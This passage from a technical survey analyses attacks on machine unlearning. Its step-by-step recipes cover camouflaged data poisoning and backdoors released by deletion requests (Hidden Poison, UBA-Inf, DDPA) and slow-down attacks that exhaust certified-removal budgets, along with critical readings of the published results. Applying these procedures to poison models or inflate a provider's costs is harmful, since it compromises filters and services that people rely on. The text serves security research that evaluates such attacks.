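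Exact unlearning therefore offers no protection. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) measured a related effect when a provider has found only some of the poisoned records in its training data. Retraining without those records undid 40.68% of the poisoning, compared with 93.72% for Schoepf's method, because the new model learned the same trigger from the poisoned records that remained.

### Camouflaged poisoning

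*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two-part design. The attack aims to make the unlearned model give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label, whereas earlier work planted records to make providers retrain more often. In the paper's example, an attacker targets a politician by making a platform's filter pass an indecent image as "safe". The attacker can time the deletion request for the week before an election.

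All the planted images keep their correct labels, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 on the 256-level scale, so a person checking the data should notice nothing. The attacker prepares them as follows:

1. Train a model on clean data.
2. Take images from the class whose label the target should wrongly receive. Alter them so that training on them also pushes the model towards that wrong label for the target. These are the poison.
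3. Train a second model on the clean data and the poison.
4. Take images from the target's true class and alter them so that training on them pushes the second model back towards the correct label. These are the camouflage.

Finding the best alterations directly would mean retraining a model for every candidate change. Di and colleagues avoid this by matching gradients at one fixed set of parameters. Write g_T for the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label, and gᵢ for the gradient on the i-th altered image with its own label. The attacker minimises

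$$\phi = 1 - \frac{g_T \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\lVert g_T \rVert \, \lVert \sum_i g_i \rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way, in which case training steps that fit the poison also fit the wrong label on the target. For the camouflage, the attacker uses the same formula with the target's correct label and the second model's parameters. The search takes 250 steps and differentiates φ with respect to the pixels at each one, which needs mixed second derivatives but no inverse Hessian.

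The attacker can make the cancellation exact in one special case, where the model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and its loss is −y·f(x). If the attacker copies each poison record with the opposite label, the two losses add up to zero whatever the parameters are. But the copies carry visibly wrong labels, and a provider can remove them by searching for images that appear with both labels.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training set. The provider retrained from scratch, and the researchers made five attempts per network. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

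| Network | Poison alone flips the target | Camouflage also hides it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The complete attack worked in 14 of 30 attempts, and camouflaging the poison failed more often than poisoning did. The paper's percentages for camouflage look higher because they count only attempts in which the poison worked. Validation accuracy hardly changed for most networks, so a provider watching overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

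The camouflage also has to be large enough to hide the poison. When poison made up 1% of the training set, camouflage of 0.5% hid it in 40% of cases and camouflage of 1% hid it in 80%. With 1.5% poison and 1% camouflage, the rate fell to 20%.

These rates are rough because they come from so few attempts. Two experiments on ResNet-18 used the same budgets, the same pixel limit and apparently the same training without data augmentation, yet camouflage succeeded 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Di and colleagues argue that a low rate doesn't prevent the attack, since an attacker can test sets of records privately and plant only one that works. Ten independent attempts at 20% would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But success in a private test doesn't guarantee success in the provider's training run, which processes the records in a different order. The attacker also needs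 access to gradients from a similar model.

### Influence functions in UBA-Inf

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) applies the two-part design to backdoors and uses influence functions to shape the camouflage. In the basic version, a poison record is an image with the trigger pattern and the attacker's label. A camouflage record starts as an image from another class, with the same trigger but its correct label. Because the trigger appears with both right and wrong labels, a model trained on both kinds of record learns only a weak link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

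The attacker then alters the camouflage images to weaken that link further. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the loss on the poison records. The influence function estimates how the loss on the poison would change if the attacker altered the pixels x of a camouflage record z and trained the model again:

$$I(z) = - \big[ \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta) \big]^{\top} H^{-1} \bar g$$

The formula uses the same mixed derivatives and inverse Hessian as the gradient in Qian and colleagues' correction attack, but replaces the gradient of the target loss with ḡ. Moving the pixels along I(z) should raise this loss, which makes the model less likely to respond to the trigger.

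In the number model with 16 and −8 planted, the fitted value is 4 and the Hessian is 7. The gradient on the poison 16 is −12 and the mixed derivative on the camouflage is −1, so I = −(−1) × (−12)/7 = −1.71. Because I is negative, the attacker should lower the camouflage number. Changing −8 to −9 moves the fitted value to 3.86 and raises the loss on 16 from 72 to 73.7, as predicted.

The attacker can't see the provider's model, so the calculation runs on a surrogate. The experiments use a public image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and an auxiliary dataset of images for the same task:

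1. Fine-tune the surrogate's last layers on the auxiliary data, the poison and the current camouflage.
2. Compute H⁻¹ḡ on the surrogate.
3. Shift every pixel of each camouflage image by half a level in the direction of the sign of I(z). Repeat this 40 times, keeping the total change within two levels out of 255.
4. Return to step 1, for eight rounds in all.

The surrogate stays fixed within a round, so the attacker can reuse H⁻¹ḡ for every image and every shift, and the whole search needs only eight solves. In the paper's text, the perturbation limit applies to the distance from the original triggered image, but the pseudocode measures the change afresh in each round, which would allow a total change of 16 levels.

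The influence step's contribution is hard to judge because the paper's main experiments don't compare the altered camouflage with the original images. The closest test is a comparison with BAMU, an earlier attack that also hides a backdoor behind camouflage but uses no influence function. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) designed BAMU for providers that retrain, and describe it in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. PUMA is an approximate unlearning method based on influence functions, and GBU is a first-order method that overwrites the deleted records with perturbed ones.

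| Stage | Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | UBA-Inf | 21.9 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| Before deletion | BAMU | 36.7 | 28.4 | 38.0 |
| After retraining | UBA-Inf | 100 | 99.9 | 92.3 |
| After retraining | BAMU | 100 | 99.6 | 88.7 |
| After PUMA | UBA-Inf | 80.4 | 81.5 | 71.7 |
| After PUMA | BAMU | 50.1 | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| After GBU | UBA-Inf | 83.6 | 80.2 | 64.3 |
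| After GBU | BAMU | 52.5 | 59.7 | 47.2 |

If the provider retrains, the influence step makes little or no difference to the final success rate. The retrained model isn't trained on the camouflage, so the camouflage's design can't affect the result, and both attacks reach success rates near 100% on two of the three datasets. Similarly, under SISA with three shards, UBA-Inf's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 12% to almost 100%.

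UBA-Inf hid the backdoor better than BAMU before unlearning, and it led by 15 to 31 points at releasing the backdoor through approximate unlearning. This may be because camouflage with more influence on the model also changes the model more when an approximate method subtracts it. But Huang, Mao and Zhong credit the improvement to both influence functions and a form of label correction, and they themselves adapted BAMU to the approximate unlearners. If label correction doesn't weaken the attack, the gap is therefore an upper estimate of what the inverse Hessian contributes in these tests.

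The surrogate also learned from images like those used to train the hidden model, because the researchers set aside a tenth of the training set as the auxiliary dataset. Changing the surrogate's architecture made little difference. Across nine pairs of surrogate and hidden model, the success rate was 16% to 28% before deletion and 75% to 90% after deletion with PUMA.

Delaying the release also helps if the provider keeps training on new data, because a model gradually forgets a backdoor. In these tests, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% about 20 epochs after the last poison arrived. Deleting the UBA-Inf camouflage at that point brought the rate back to 70–80%, and the rate took another 80 epochs to fall below 50%.

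Other attacks require less of the attacker. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both kinds of records without access to the provider's model. *BadFU* (2025) applies the design to federated learning, where one malicious participant trains on poison and camouflage and later asks the others to forget the camouflage. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) takes poison only from the attacker's target class and camouflage only from other classes, so every planted record can keep its true label. A backdoor still leaves traces in the model after the attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, by Song, Zhao and colleagues, proposes a backdoor that the attacker can later remove through unlearning.

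### Strengthening a trigger without camouflage

Some attackers skip the camouflage and use the deletion itself to build or strengthen a backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* includes the attack without poisoning mentioned earlier, search for a set of the attacker's own records to delete and a trigger τ that works on the resulting model. With ωⱼ = 1 for a record to delete and 0 for one to keep, the search minimises

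$$\alpha \sum_k \ell(x_k, y_k; \theta_u) + \beta \sum_k \ell(x_k + \tau, y_t; \theta_u) + \gamma \sum_j \omega_j$$

The first term keeps the unlearned model accurate on clean test images. The second makes it give the attacker's label y_t when the trigger is present, and the third keeps the number of records in the request small. The search alternates between improving the trigger and improving the choice of records, and replaces the count with a smooth curve. As printed, the formula still uses a hard cut-off at 0.5 to select records for the update, so the first two terms give no gradient for choosing records. The researchers' code presumably weights each record's gradient instead, as Zhao and colleagues do in their static attack.

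In the second version, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and hides it in the high and middle frequencies of a few training images from the target class. The images keep their correct labels. The attacker then selects deletions that strengthen the trigger. The table shows the results of both versions against first-order unlearning of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Success" is the attack success rate, "accuracy" is accuracy on clean images, and all figures are percentages.

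| Attacker's share of the training data | No poison: deleted | No poison: success | No poison: accuracy | 1% poison: deleted | 1% poison: success | 1% poison: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 1.6 | 58.4 | 86.1 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 4.1 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 92.3 | 78.9 | 3.9 | 86.3 | 79.4 |

The attack does better without poison because the attacker can design the trigger to suit the unlearned model. That makes it hard to tell how much the deletion contributes. Even when nobody has attacked a model, some small changes will push many different images towards one class, and a search for τ would tend to find them. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare their attack with random deletions and a random trigger, a combination that succeeded about 2% of the time. A fairer comparison would pair random deletions with an optimised trigger.

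The version with poison gives clearer evidence because the attack and the random deletions use the same trigger. At 1% poison, the trigger worked 37.4% of the time before any deletion. Chosen deletions raised this to as much as 86.3%, while random deletions of the same size lowered it to between 24% and 31%. The attack also reduced accuracy, from 90.8% to 79.4% in the strongest case, though random deletions alone would have lowered it to 83.0%.

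Both versions also transferred from surrogate models. When the attacker held 40% of the training data, success rates ranged from 22% to 65% without poison and from 49% to 77% with it. Few contributors to a real service would hold that large a share.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi et al., 2025) presents an attack that deletes only clean records. During training, the attacker plants a weak trigger signal spread over several classes. The attacker then requests the deletion of selected clean records, and unlearning them amplifies the signal. In the camouflage attacks, the deletion request contains doctored images that a provider could inspect. Here the doctored images stay in the training set, so a provider inspecting the request would see only unaltered records.

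The amplification must come either from deleting records that strongly counteract the trigger or from an unlearning update that moves the model further than retraining would. The increase in poison's share of the data is too small to explain it. If 1% of the training set is poison, deleting 5% of the clean records raises that share to only 1.05%. Full retraining would distinguish the two explanations, because the amplification would remain only if the choice of deleted records contributed to it.

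### DDPA and targets chosen after training

An attacker who uses camouflage has to decide on the target before planting anything. Zhou and colleagues try to remove this restriction with DDPA, the Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack. The attacker plants several groups of records, each of which pulls the parameters in its own direction. Deleting a group removes its pull, so the attacker can steer the model after training by choosing which groups to delete. This requires knowing the architecture, the training process and the parameters at the time of the attack. The steps are:

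1. Pick clean records at random as candidate group centres.
2. Keep centres for which the loss is close to convex, so that deletions have predictable effects.
3. Map each centre to a vector in parameter space, and adjust the set so that the vectors spread out evenly.
4. Generate similar records around each centre, for example from a normal distribution, and plant them.
5. After training, choose the parameters w_t that the model should have. If its current parameters are w, delete groups whose removal moves the model along w_t − w.

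For step 2, the attacker compares the loss with its convex envelope, which is the highest convex function that never rises above the loss. Suppose the loss is 0, 3 and 2 at three equally spaced points. A straight line between the end points has the value 1 in the middle, so the envelope there is 1 and the gap is 2. If the middle value were 0.5, the three points would already be convex and the gap would be zero. The attacker looks for centres with the smallest worst-case gap.

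Finding a convex envelope is hard in general, so Zhou and colleagues look for the highest flat surface that stays below the loss at the corners and along the edges of a region. Their theorem for this step covers only convex functions of two variables. A convex function is its own envelope, so it needs no approximation. Even if the gap between one record's loss and its envelope is small, that doesn't make the full training loss convex, so the model may still settle in any of many minima.

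Step 3 arranges the vectors as a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. With three corners it is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. The search makes the simplex large and puts its centre at the origin. This arrangement suits an attacker who can delete records but not add them. Take three groups whose vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting a group moves the model by the opposite of its vector, so deleting the first moves it by (−1, 0), and deleting the other two moves it by (1, 0). By deleting suitable portions of the groups, the attacker can move the model in any direction in the plane.

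Three groups can move the model only within the plane, and in general K groups arranged this way cover at most K − 1 independent directions. The paper's tests on Tiny ImageNet use a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. If the attacker controlled 5% of a training set of 100,000 images and made every record its own group, the groups would cover at most 4,999 directions. The part of a randomly chosen displacement that lies within those directions would have about 2% of the full length, so the deletions could hardly bring the model any closer to the chosen parameters.

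Zhou and colleagues state a theorem about the share of parameter space that the simplex occupies. They divide the volume of a simplex with K − 1 dimensions by the volume of a region with as many dimensions as the parameter space. These volumes can't be compared. A triangle drawn in a room, for example, has an area but fills none of the room. The true share is zero unless there are more groups than parameters.

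However, an attacker can change a prediction without reaching particular parameters. Flipping one image's label only requires closing the gap between two class scores, and almost any set of directions allows some movement that does this. But if only 2% of the gradient of the score gap lies within the available directions, the attacker must move the model about 50 times as far as with a free choice of direction, which will probably damage other predictions. Well-chosen groups may need a much shorter movement, because real gradients are not random and similar images tend to affect the same parameters.

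The attacker has to plant the records before the provider trains on them, so the groups' directions may also change before deletion. An attacker who knows the final parameters can recalculate which deletions to request, but by then the vectors may no longer form a regular simplex.

The experiments support a narrower kind of flexibility than the geometry suggests, because switching among 20 classes requires far fewer directions than reaching any point in parameter space. In the target-agnostic test, Zhou and colleagues gave rival attacks up to 20 possible target classes and made them divide their poison among all the classes. DDPA's success rate reached 88.3%, while the weakest rival's fell to 5.9%.

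The researchers also removed each half of the method in turn. On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training data deleted, the convex approximation alone gave success rates of 80% to 81% across five unlearning methods, and the simplex alone gave 81% to 82%. The full method gave 88% to 92%. None of these tests removed both halves at once, so it isn't clear how much of the 80% would remain if the attacker planted the groups at random.

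## Making unlearning itself more expensive

An attacker who plants records can aim to increase the provider's computing bill rather than change the model's predictions. This works against unlearning methods that retrain fully when their estimated error grows too large, because the attacker can plant records whose deletion adds a lot to that estimate. The best-studied target is certified removal, the noisy Newton method of Guo and colleagues.

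### Certified removal and its error budget

Certified removal limits how well anyone can tell the unlearned model θᵤ from the retrained model θ_R. For every set T of possible models, it guarantees that

$$P(\theta_u \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(\theta_R \in T) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with θᵤ and θ_R exchanged. With ε = 1, no outcome is more than 2.72 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from a small allowance δ.

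The Newton step usually leaves a small error, which the provider measures by the gradient residual norm, the length of the retain-set loss gradient at the unlearned parameters. For a convex loss, this norm is zero only at the minimum that retraining would reach. When 10 is deleted from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gradient is 4 × (θ − 2.5), so the norm is 3.6 after the first-order update to 3.4, 1.2 after the influence estimate of 2.8, and zero after the Newton step.

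A nonzero residual can reveal something about the deleted record. To hide the residual, the provider adds a term b·θ to the training loss, where b is a random vector whose entries have standard deviation σ. A model with residual u then exactly minimizes the loss with b − u in place of b. If u is short compared with σ, b − u is almost as likely to be drawn as b, so an observer can't distinguish an imperfect deletion from retraining with different noise.

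The noise can hide only a limited residual. The limit, or error budget, is σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)), which is 2.28 for σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. At each deletion, the provider adds an upper bound on the new residual to a running total β:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma \, \lVert X \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_2 \, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert_2$$

Here Δθ is the update, X is the matrix of retained records, ‖X‖₂ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector, and γ is a bound on how fast the loss's second derivative changes. If β exceeds the budget, the provider retrains from scratch with fresh noise and resets β to zero.

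Doubling an update's length without changing its direction quadruples the budget it uses. Guo and colleagues found the longest updates for oddly shaped digits and the shortest for typical ones, so even honest users' deletions use different amounts of budget. The attack needs a loss such as that of logistic regression, because with a squared-error loss γ is zero and deletions use no budget.

The running total overstates the error. In tests on handwritten digits, the true residual stayed far below it. Part of the gap comes from γ, the bound on how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. Guo and colleagues set γ to 0.25 for logistic regression, but 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, is enough. Using this value would make the budget last 2.6 times as long for both honest and malicious deletions.

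### The slow-down attack

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, designed an attack that uses up the budget quickly. The attacker controls several user accounts, alters the features of some records before training and leaves their labels unchanged. Write P for the planted records, B for everyone else's records, and C for the estimated cost of deleting P. The attacker solves

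$$\max_{P} \; C(\hat\theta, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; B \cup P), \quad \lVert x_i - x_i^0 \rVert \le r$$

where L is the training loss without the noise term, xᵢ⁰ is the original version of record i, and r is the perturbation limit. Retraining dominates the provider's bill, so C is the amount that the deletion adds to β, without the constant γ. The search runs for ten rounds:

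1. Train a model on B and P, and compute the update for deleting all of P.
2. Differentiate C with respect to the planted features.
3. Scale the gradient for each record to length one and move the record along it, shortening the step if C doesn't rise enough.
4. Bring any record outside the perturbation limit or the valid range of values back within bounds.

Changing a planted record also changes the trained model, so step 2 includes the derivative of θ̂ with respect to the record. This derivative is −H⁻¹ times the mixed second derivatives of the loss, so the attacker needs the inverse Hessian even before considering the provider's update.

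The unlearning algorithm printed in *Hard to Forget* uses the Hessian of the full data, but the bound on the residual holds for the retain-set Hessian. In the five-number model, the full-data update leaves a residual of 1.2, while the bound adds nothing to β. Reproductions of the attack need to use the retain-set Hessian for the budget to guarantee removal.

### Cheaper cost functions

Marchant and colleagues tried two simpler versions of C. The first is the length of the update, ‖Δθ‖₂, which avoids multiplying by X. The second is the length of the summed gradients on the planted records. The regularisation term, a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, makes every curvature at least about λ times the number of records. Dividing the gradient length by this minimum curvature therefore gives an upper limit on the update length, which the attacker can compute without a Hessian.

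This second version ignores the direction of the gradient. In the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 1, record A has the longer gradient, but deleting it moves the model by 0.3, while deleting record B moves it by 2.

The attacker can also treat the model as independent of the planted records, training once on the clean data and holding θ̂ fixed throughout the search. This shortcut removes the retraining in step 1 and the derivative through training in step 2. The attacker avoids the inverse Hessian altogether only by combining this shortcut with the gradient length.

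The table compares the options on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with λ = 0.001 and σ = 10. The retrain interval is the number of deletions the provider handles before the first retraining. The retrain rate is the share of deletions that trigger retraining when the attacker deletes 500 planted records one by one. For honest deletions, the interval is 132 and the rate is 0.66%.

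| Cost function | Model held fixed | Retrain interval | Preparation time (seconds) | Retrain rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to β | no | 7.0 | 39.2 | 7.9 |
| Addition to β | yes | 7.1 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| Update length | no | 8.0 | 29.0 | 5.1 |
| Update length | yes | 8.2 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Gradient length | no | 16.3 | 23.1 | 4.7 |
| Gradient length | yes | 19.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Using the update length with a fixed model weakens the attack only slightly. The retraining interval rises from 7.0 to 8.2 deletions, and preparation takes less than a quarter of the time. The version without an inverse Hessian takes 9% of the time, but the provider handles nearly three times as many deletions before the first retraining. The gap is smaller over 500 deletions, with a retrain rate of 4.6% compared with 8.1% for the strongest option.

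Accounting for the planted records' effect on training didn't reliably help. For the update length, it lowered the retrain rate from 7.7% to 5.1%. The search optimizes the planted records for a single request that deletes all of them, but the test deletes them one by one, so a more exact search won't necessarily produce a stronger attack.

### How regularisation and noise change the result

The provider can make the budget last longer by regularising more strongly, which usually shortens the updates, or by adding more noise, which enlarges the budget. The next table shows how both settings affect the same digit classifier when the attacker uses the update length with a fixed model. Accuracy is for honest data, before any deletion.

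| σ | λ | Accuracy (%) | Interval, honest | Interval, attack | Rate, honest (%) | Rate, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2 | 3.6 | 0.07 | 21.7 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 16.3 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8 | 16.4 | 0.22 | 5.7 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6 | 188 | 48.4 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2 | 9.3 | 0.27 | 9.7 | 26.8 |
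| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4 | 132 | 8.2 | 0.66 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6 | 1,640 | 512 | 0 | 0.13 |

With the strongest regularisation and the larger noise, the provider handled 512 malicious deletions before it had to retrain, but accuracy was about four points lower than with the best setting. More noise doesn't help if regularisation is too weak to hold the parameters in place. With σ = 10 and λ = 0.00001, even honest deletions forced retraining every time.

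The retrain interval can overstate an attack's lasting harm. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the first malicious deletion always triggered retraining, but over 500 deletions, only 37.8% did. Marchant and colleagues planted one record for the first test and 500 for the second, and a record optimised alone can be more potent than one optimised as part of a large group.

The attack needs fairly large changes to the images. In the main tests, the attacker could change each image by a total of 39.2, where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn 39 of the 784 pixels from black to white. With a tenth of that allowance, the interval fell only from 131 to 72. Limiting the change to 0.05 for each pixel gave an interval of 82, and even that limit is looser than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that Qian and colleagues used in most of their correction attacks.

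The planted records made up less than 1% of the training set, and in the interval tests they changed the initial accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a provider watching accuracy would notice little. The interval fell from 72 to 19 on the full set of ten digits, from 119 to 39 on images of clothing, and from 42 to 9 on motion-sensor data. An attacker without the provider's training data or model state did about as well using similar data. All of these results are for logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about deep networks.

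### From retraining frequency to computing cost

Suppose, for illustration, an update takes 1 unit of computation and retraining takes 100. If honest deletions trigger retraining every 100 requests, those requests take 100 + 100 = 200 units, an average of 2 each. If malicious deletions trigger it every 2 requests, the two take 2 + 100 = 102 units, an average of 51 each. The attack makes each deletion take about 25 times as much computation, although this is still about half as much as retraining for every request.

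For the digit classifier, Guo and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds for a removal and 15.6 seconds for training, a ratio of 390. Combining this ratio with the retrain rates for λ = 0.001 and σ = 10 gives an average of 3.6 units per honest deletion and 31 per malicious one. With σ = 1, the averages are 23 and 210. Unlearning still takes less computation than retraining for every request in both settings, but at σ = 1 malicious deletions take more than half as much on average.

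### Whether newer certified methods remove the trigger

Hessian-free online unlearning has no retraining trigger. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, compute in advance how leaving out each record would have changed training. For a given record, they follow the difference a between the two training runs from step to step:

$$a_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, a_t + \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \, g_t$$

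H_t is the Hessian on the batch at step t, η_t is the learning rate, |B_t| is the batch size, and g_t is the record's gradient. The last term appears only when the batch contains the record. The provider stores the final vector for each record and deletes a record by adding its vector, plus some noise, to the parameters. Deletion time therefore doesn't depend on the record's contents.

The burden moves to precomputation and storage. For n records and p parameters, precomputation takes time proportional to n²p, because the provider must follow every record through training before knowing which ones people will ask to delete. Storage is proportional to np. For a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the stored vectors would take up about 2.2 terabytes.

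In a test on handwritten digits, Qiao and colleagues deleted 20% of the training records one at a time. For logistic regression, all the deletions took 0.007 seconds in total, after 220 seconds of precomputation. The reported speed-up implies that retraining after each deletion would have taken about 680 seconds in total. Precomputation therefore saves time overall once people delete more than about 6.5% of the records. For a small neural network, the same calculation gives about 15%.

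An attacker may still be able to lower accuracy by planting records with large gradients. The noise must cover the method's error, and the theoretical bound on that error grows with the largest gradient seen in training, so these records could force the provider to add more noise. Many deletions can also reduce accuracy so much that the provider wants to repair the model. Qiao and colleagues propose fine-tuning it and updating the stored vectors, but they describe this repair as a heuristic without the certified guarantee. The guarantee for their neural network is already very weak, because ε = 100 allows one outcome to be about 10⁴³ times as likely under unlearning as under retraining.

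*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead uses the same number of noisy gradient steps on the retained data for every request. The noise depends on how many records each request deletes, on its privacy level and on limits that hold for every possible record. For smooth, strongly convex losses, a planted record's contents therefore can't increase the number of steps or the noise.

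Their guarantee also assumes that users don't react to the released models and that separate requests are independent. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise covers repeated deletions only if requesters don't adapt. An attacker with several accounts can violate the independence assumption by coordinating requests. Benarroch and colleagues require the provider to treat such requests as one group or certify them jointly, and larger groups need more noise. If the provider misses the coordination, the running time stays fixed but the privacy guarantee may no longer hold.

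The method in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) still has a trigger for extra computation, but a milder one. For each deletion, the provider takes up to three Newton steps using conjugate gradient, and measures the actual gradient residual after each step instead of adding up upper bounds. If the residual is still too large after the third step, the provider runs gradient descent from the current parameters until the residual is small enough, which should usually take less computation than retraining from scratch.

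Shang and colleagues prove that one to three steps are enough with high probability, depending on the guarantee and whether the provider may keep an unpublished copy of the model. The proof assumes the training data come from a well-behaved random distribution. Planted records don't come from such a distribution, so an attacker could search for records whose deletion leaves a large residual and makes the provider run the extra gradient descent.

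## Comparing the computing cost and strength of the attacks

The running time and the accuracy drop in a paper on unlearning attacks often come from different experiments. The time may be for a single run, while the drop is the best result from dozens. Some reported times also exclude training a surrogate model, and others exclude the trial deletions the attacker needs. Either omission can change which attack appears to take the least computation.

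### A procedure for a fair comparison

Two attacks are comparable only if they have the same goal, access to the model, forget-set size and perturbation limit, and target the same unlearning method. The forget-set size should be given both as a number of records and as a share of the training set. Huang and colleagues submit at most 100 images for deletion, which is 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training set, while the smallest DDPA test deletes 5% of its training set.

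Perturbation limits in different norms have to be converted before they can be compared. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7, in the L2 norm. On the same pixel scale, an L2 limit of 10 therefore allows much larger perturbations than an L∞ limit of 8/255.

To match the unlearner, an attacker must also match its settings. When Zhou and colleagues tested DDPA on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 24.2% at an unlearning rate of 0.001 and 92.0% at 0.00001. The success rate also varied with how long the provider trained the model, from 39.2% after 30 passes over the training data to 92.0% after 150.

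Once these conditions match, the computation for attacking n targets is roughly

$$C(n) = M + B + n\,k\,(R + Q\,u)$$

M is the computation for training surrogate models, B is the computation for building records that serve every target, and R is the computation for one search aimed at one target. Q is the number of trial unlearning runs in that search, u is the computation for each trial, and k is the number of settings the attacker tries.

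Which attack needs less computation can depend on the number of targets. Suppose one attack takes 20 units of computation to build records for all targets and 1 more unit per target, while another takes 10 units per target. The second needs less computation for one target (10 units versus 21) but more for three (30 versus 23).

The term k matters because published accuracy drops are often the best of many settings. White-box attackers can try every setting on their own copy of the model and submit the most harmful forget set, so they can realistically get the best result, but it takes k times as much computation. An attacker with only a surrogate can't see which setting does the most harm to the hidden model. Huang and colleagues' definition of accuracy drop implies that they picked their best surrogate runs by measuring the hidden model. If so, a real attacker would usually do worse than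 the reported mean of 48.4 points for ten images.

### Why accuracy drop and success rate need separate rankings

One attack's accuracy drop can't be compared with another's success rate to decide which is stronger, because the answer depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a model correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images. An attack that makes it misclassify 1,000 more lowers its accuracy by 10 points. Another makes it misclassify only nine more, all among ten images the attacker chose, so its success rate is 90% but accuracy drops by 0.09 points. The first attack is better for someone who wants to ruin the service, and the second is better for someone who wants to get particular images past a filter.

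A high success rate can also come from general damage to the model. Reducing a ten-class model to random guessing gives a success rate of 90% if any wrong label counts as a success, but only 10% if it must be one particular wrong label.

The measured success rate also depends on the choice of test inputs. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Zhou and colleagues, the models classify only about half of the test images correctly. On randomly chosen images, the success rate for causing any wrong label would start at about 50%, before the attacker deletes anything. Most of the reported rates before any deletion are zero, so the researchers must have selected inputs that the model originally classified correctly.

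Zhou and colleagues also treat a drop in overall accuracy after deletion as evidence of a more effective attack. For a targeted attack, this drop is closer to a disadvantage, because the provider can notice wider damage more easily. A tester can set a limit on the accuracy drop, such as one point, and rank the targeted attacks that stay within it by success rate.

### Running times for altered records

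Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 search steps on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor and averaged the times over five runs. The table lists these times in seconds and the mean accuracy drops on the retain set in percentage points. The white-box drops are for plain gradient ascent, and the black-box drops appear to be as well.

| Data | Images | White-box time | White-box drop | Black-box time | Black-box drop |
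|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72 | 90.7 | 553 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 71 | 93.2 | 545 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 71 | 91.9 | 549 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 72 | 92.4 | 550 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 808 | 32.0 | 945 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 795 | 79.6 | 1,053 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 1,095 | 94.8 | 1,497 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 1,758 | 96.7 | 2,200 | 26.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack takes about an eighth as long as the black-box attack and does at least twice as much damage. On ImageNet, it is only slightly faster, and with ten images it is weaker. Access to the parameters can't itself weaken an attacker, who could always run the black-box search instead. The gradient search probably got stuck on some of the five forget sets, as the standard deviation of its drop was 26.8 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that unlearning is especially sensitive when the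 forget set is small.

Each row's time is for one setting run for 1,000 steps, while its drop is an average of the best results from a grid of settings. The white-box grid combines six step sizes from 0.1 to 5 with run lengths of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps. Running all 24 combinations takes 51,000 steps, or about an hour for a CIFAR-10 forget set. For ImageNet, it takes about 11 hours with ten images and 25 hours with a hundred.

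An attacker can shorten this search by using a pattern from the CIFAR-10 experiments, where small step sizes worked better for small forget sets and larger sets needed more and larger steps.

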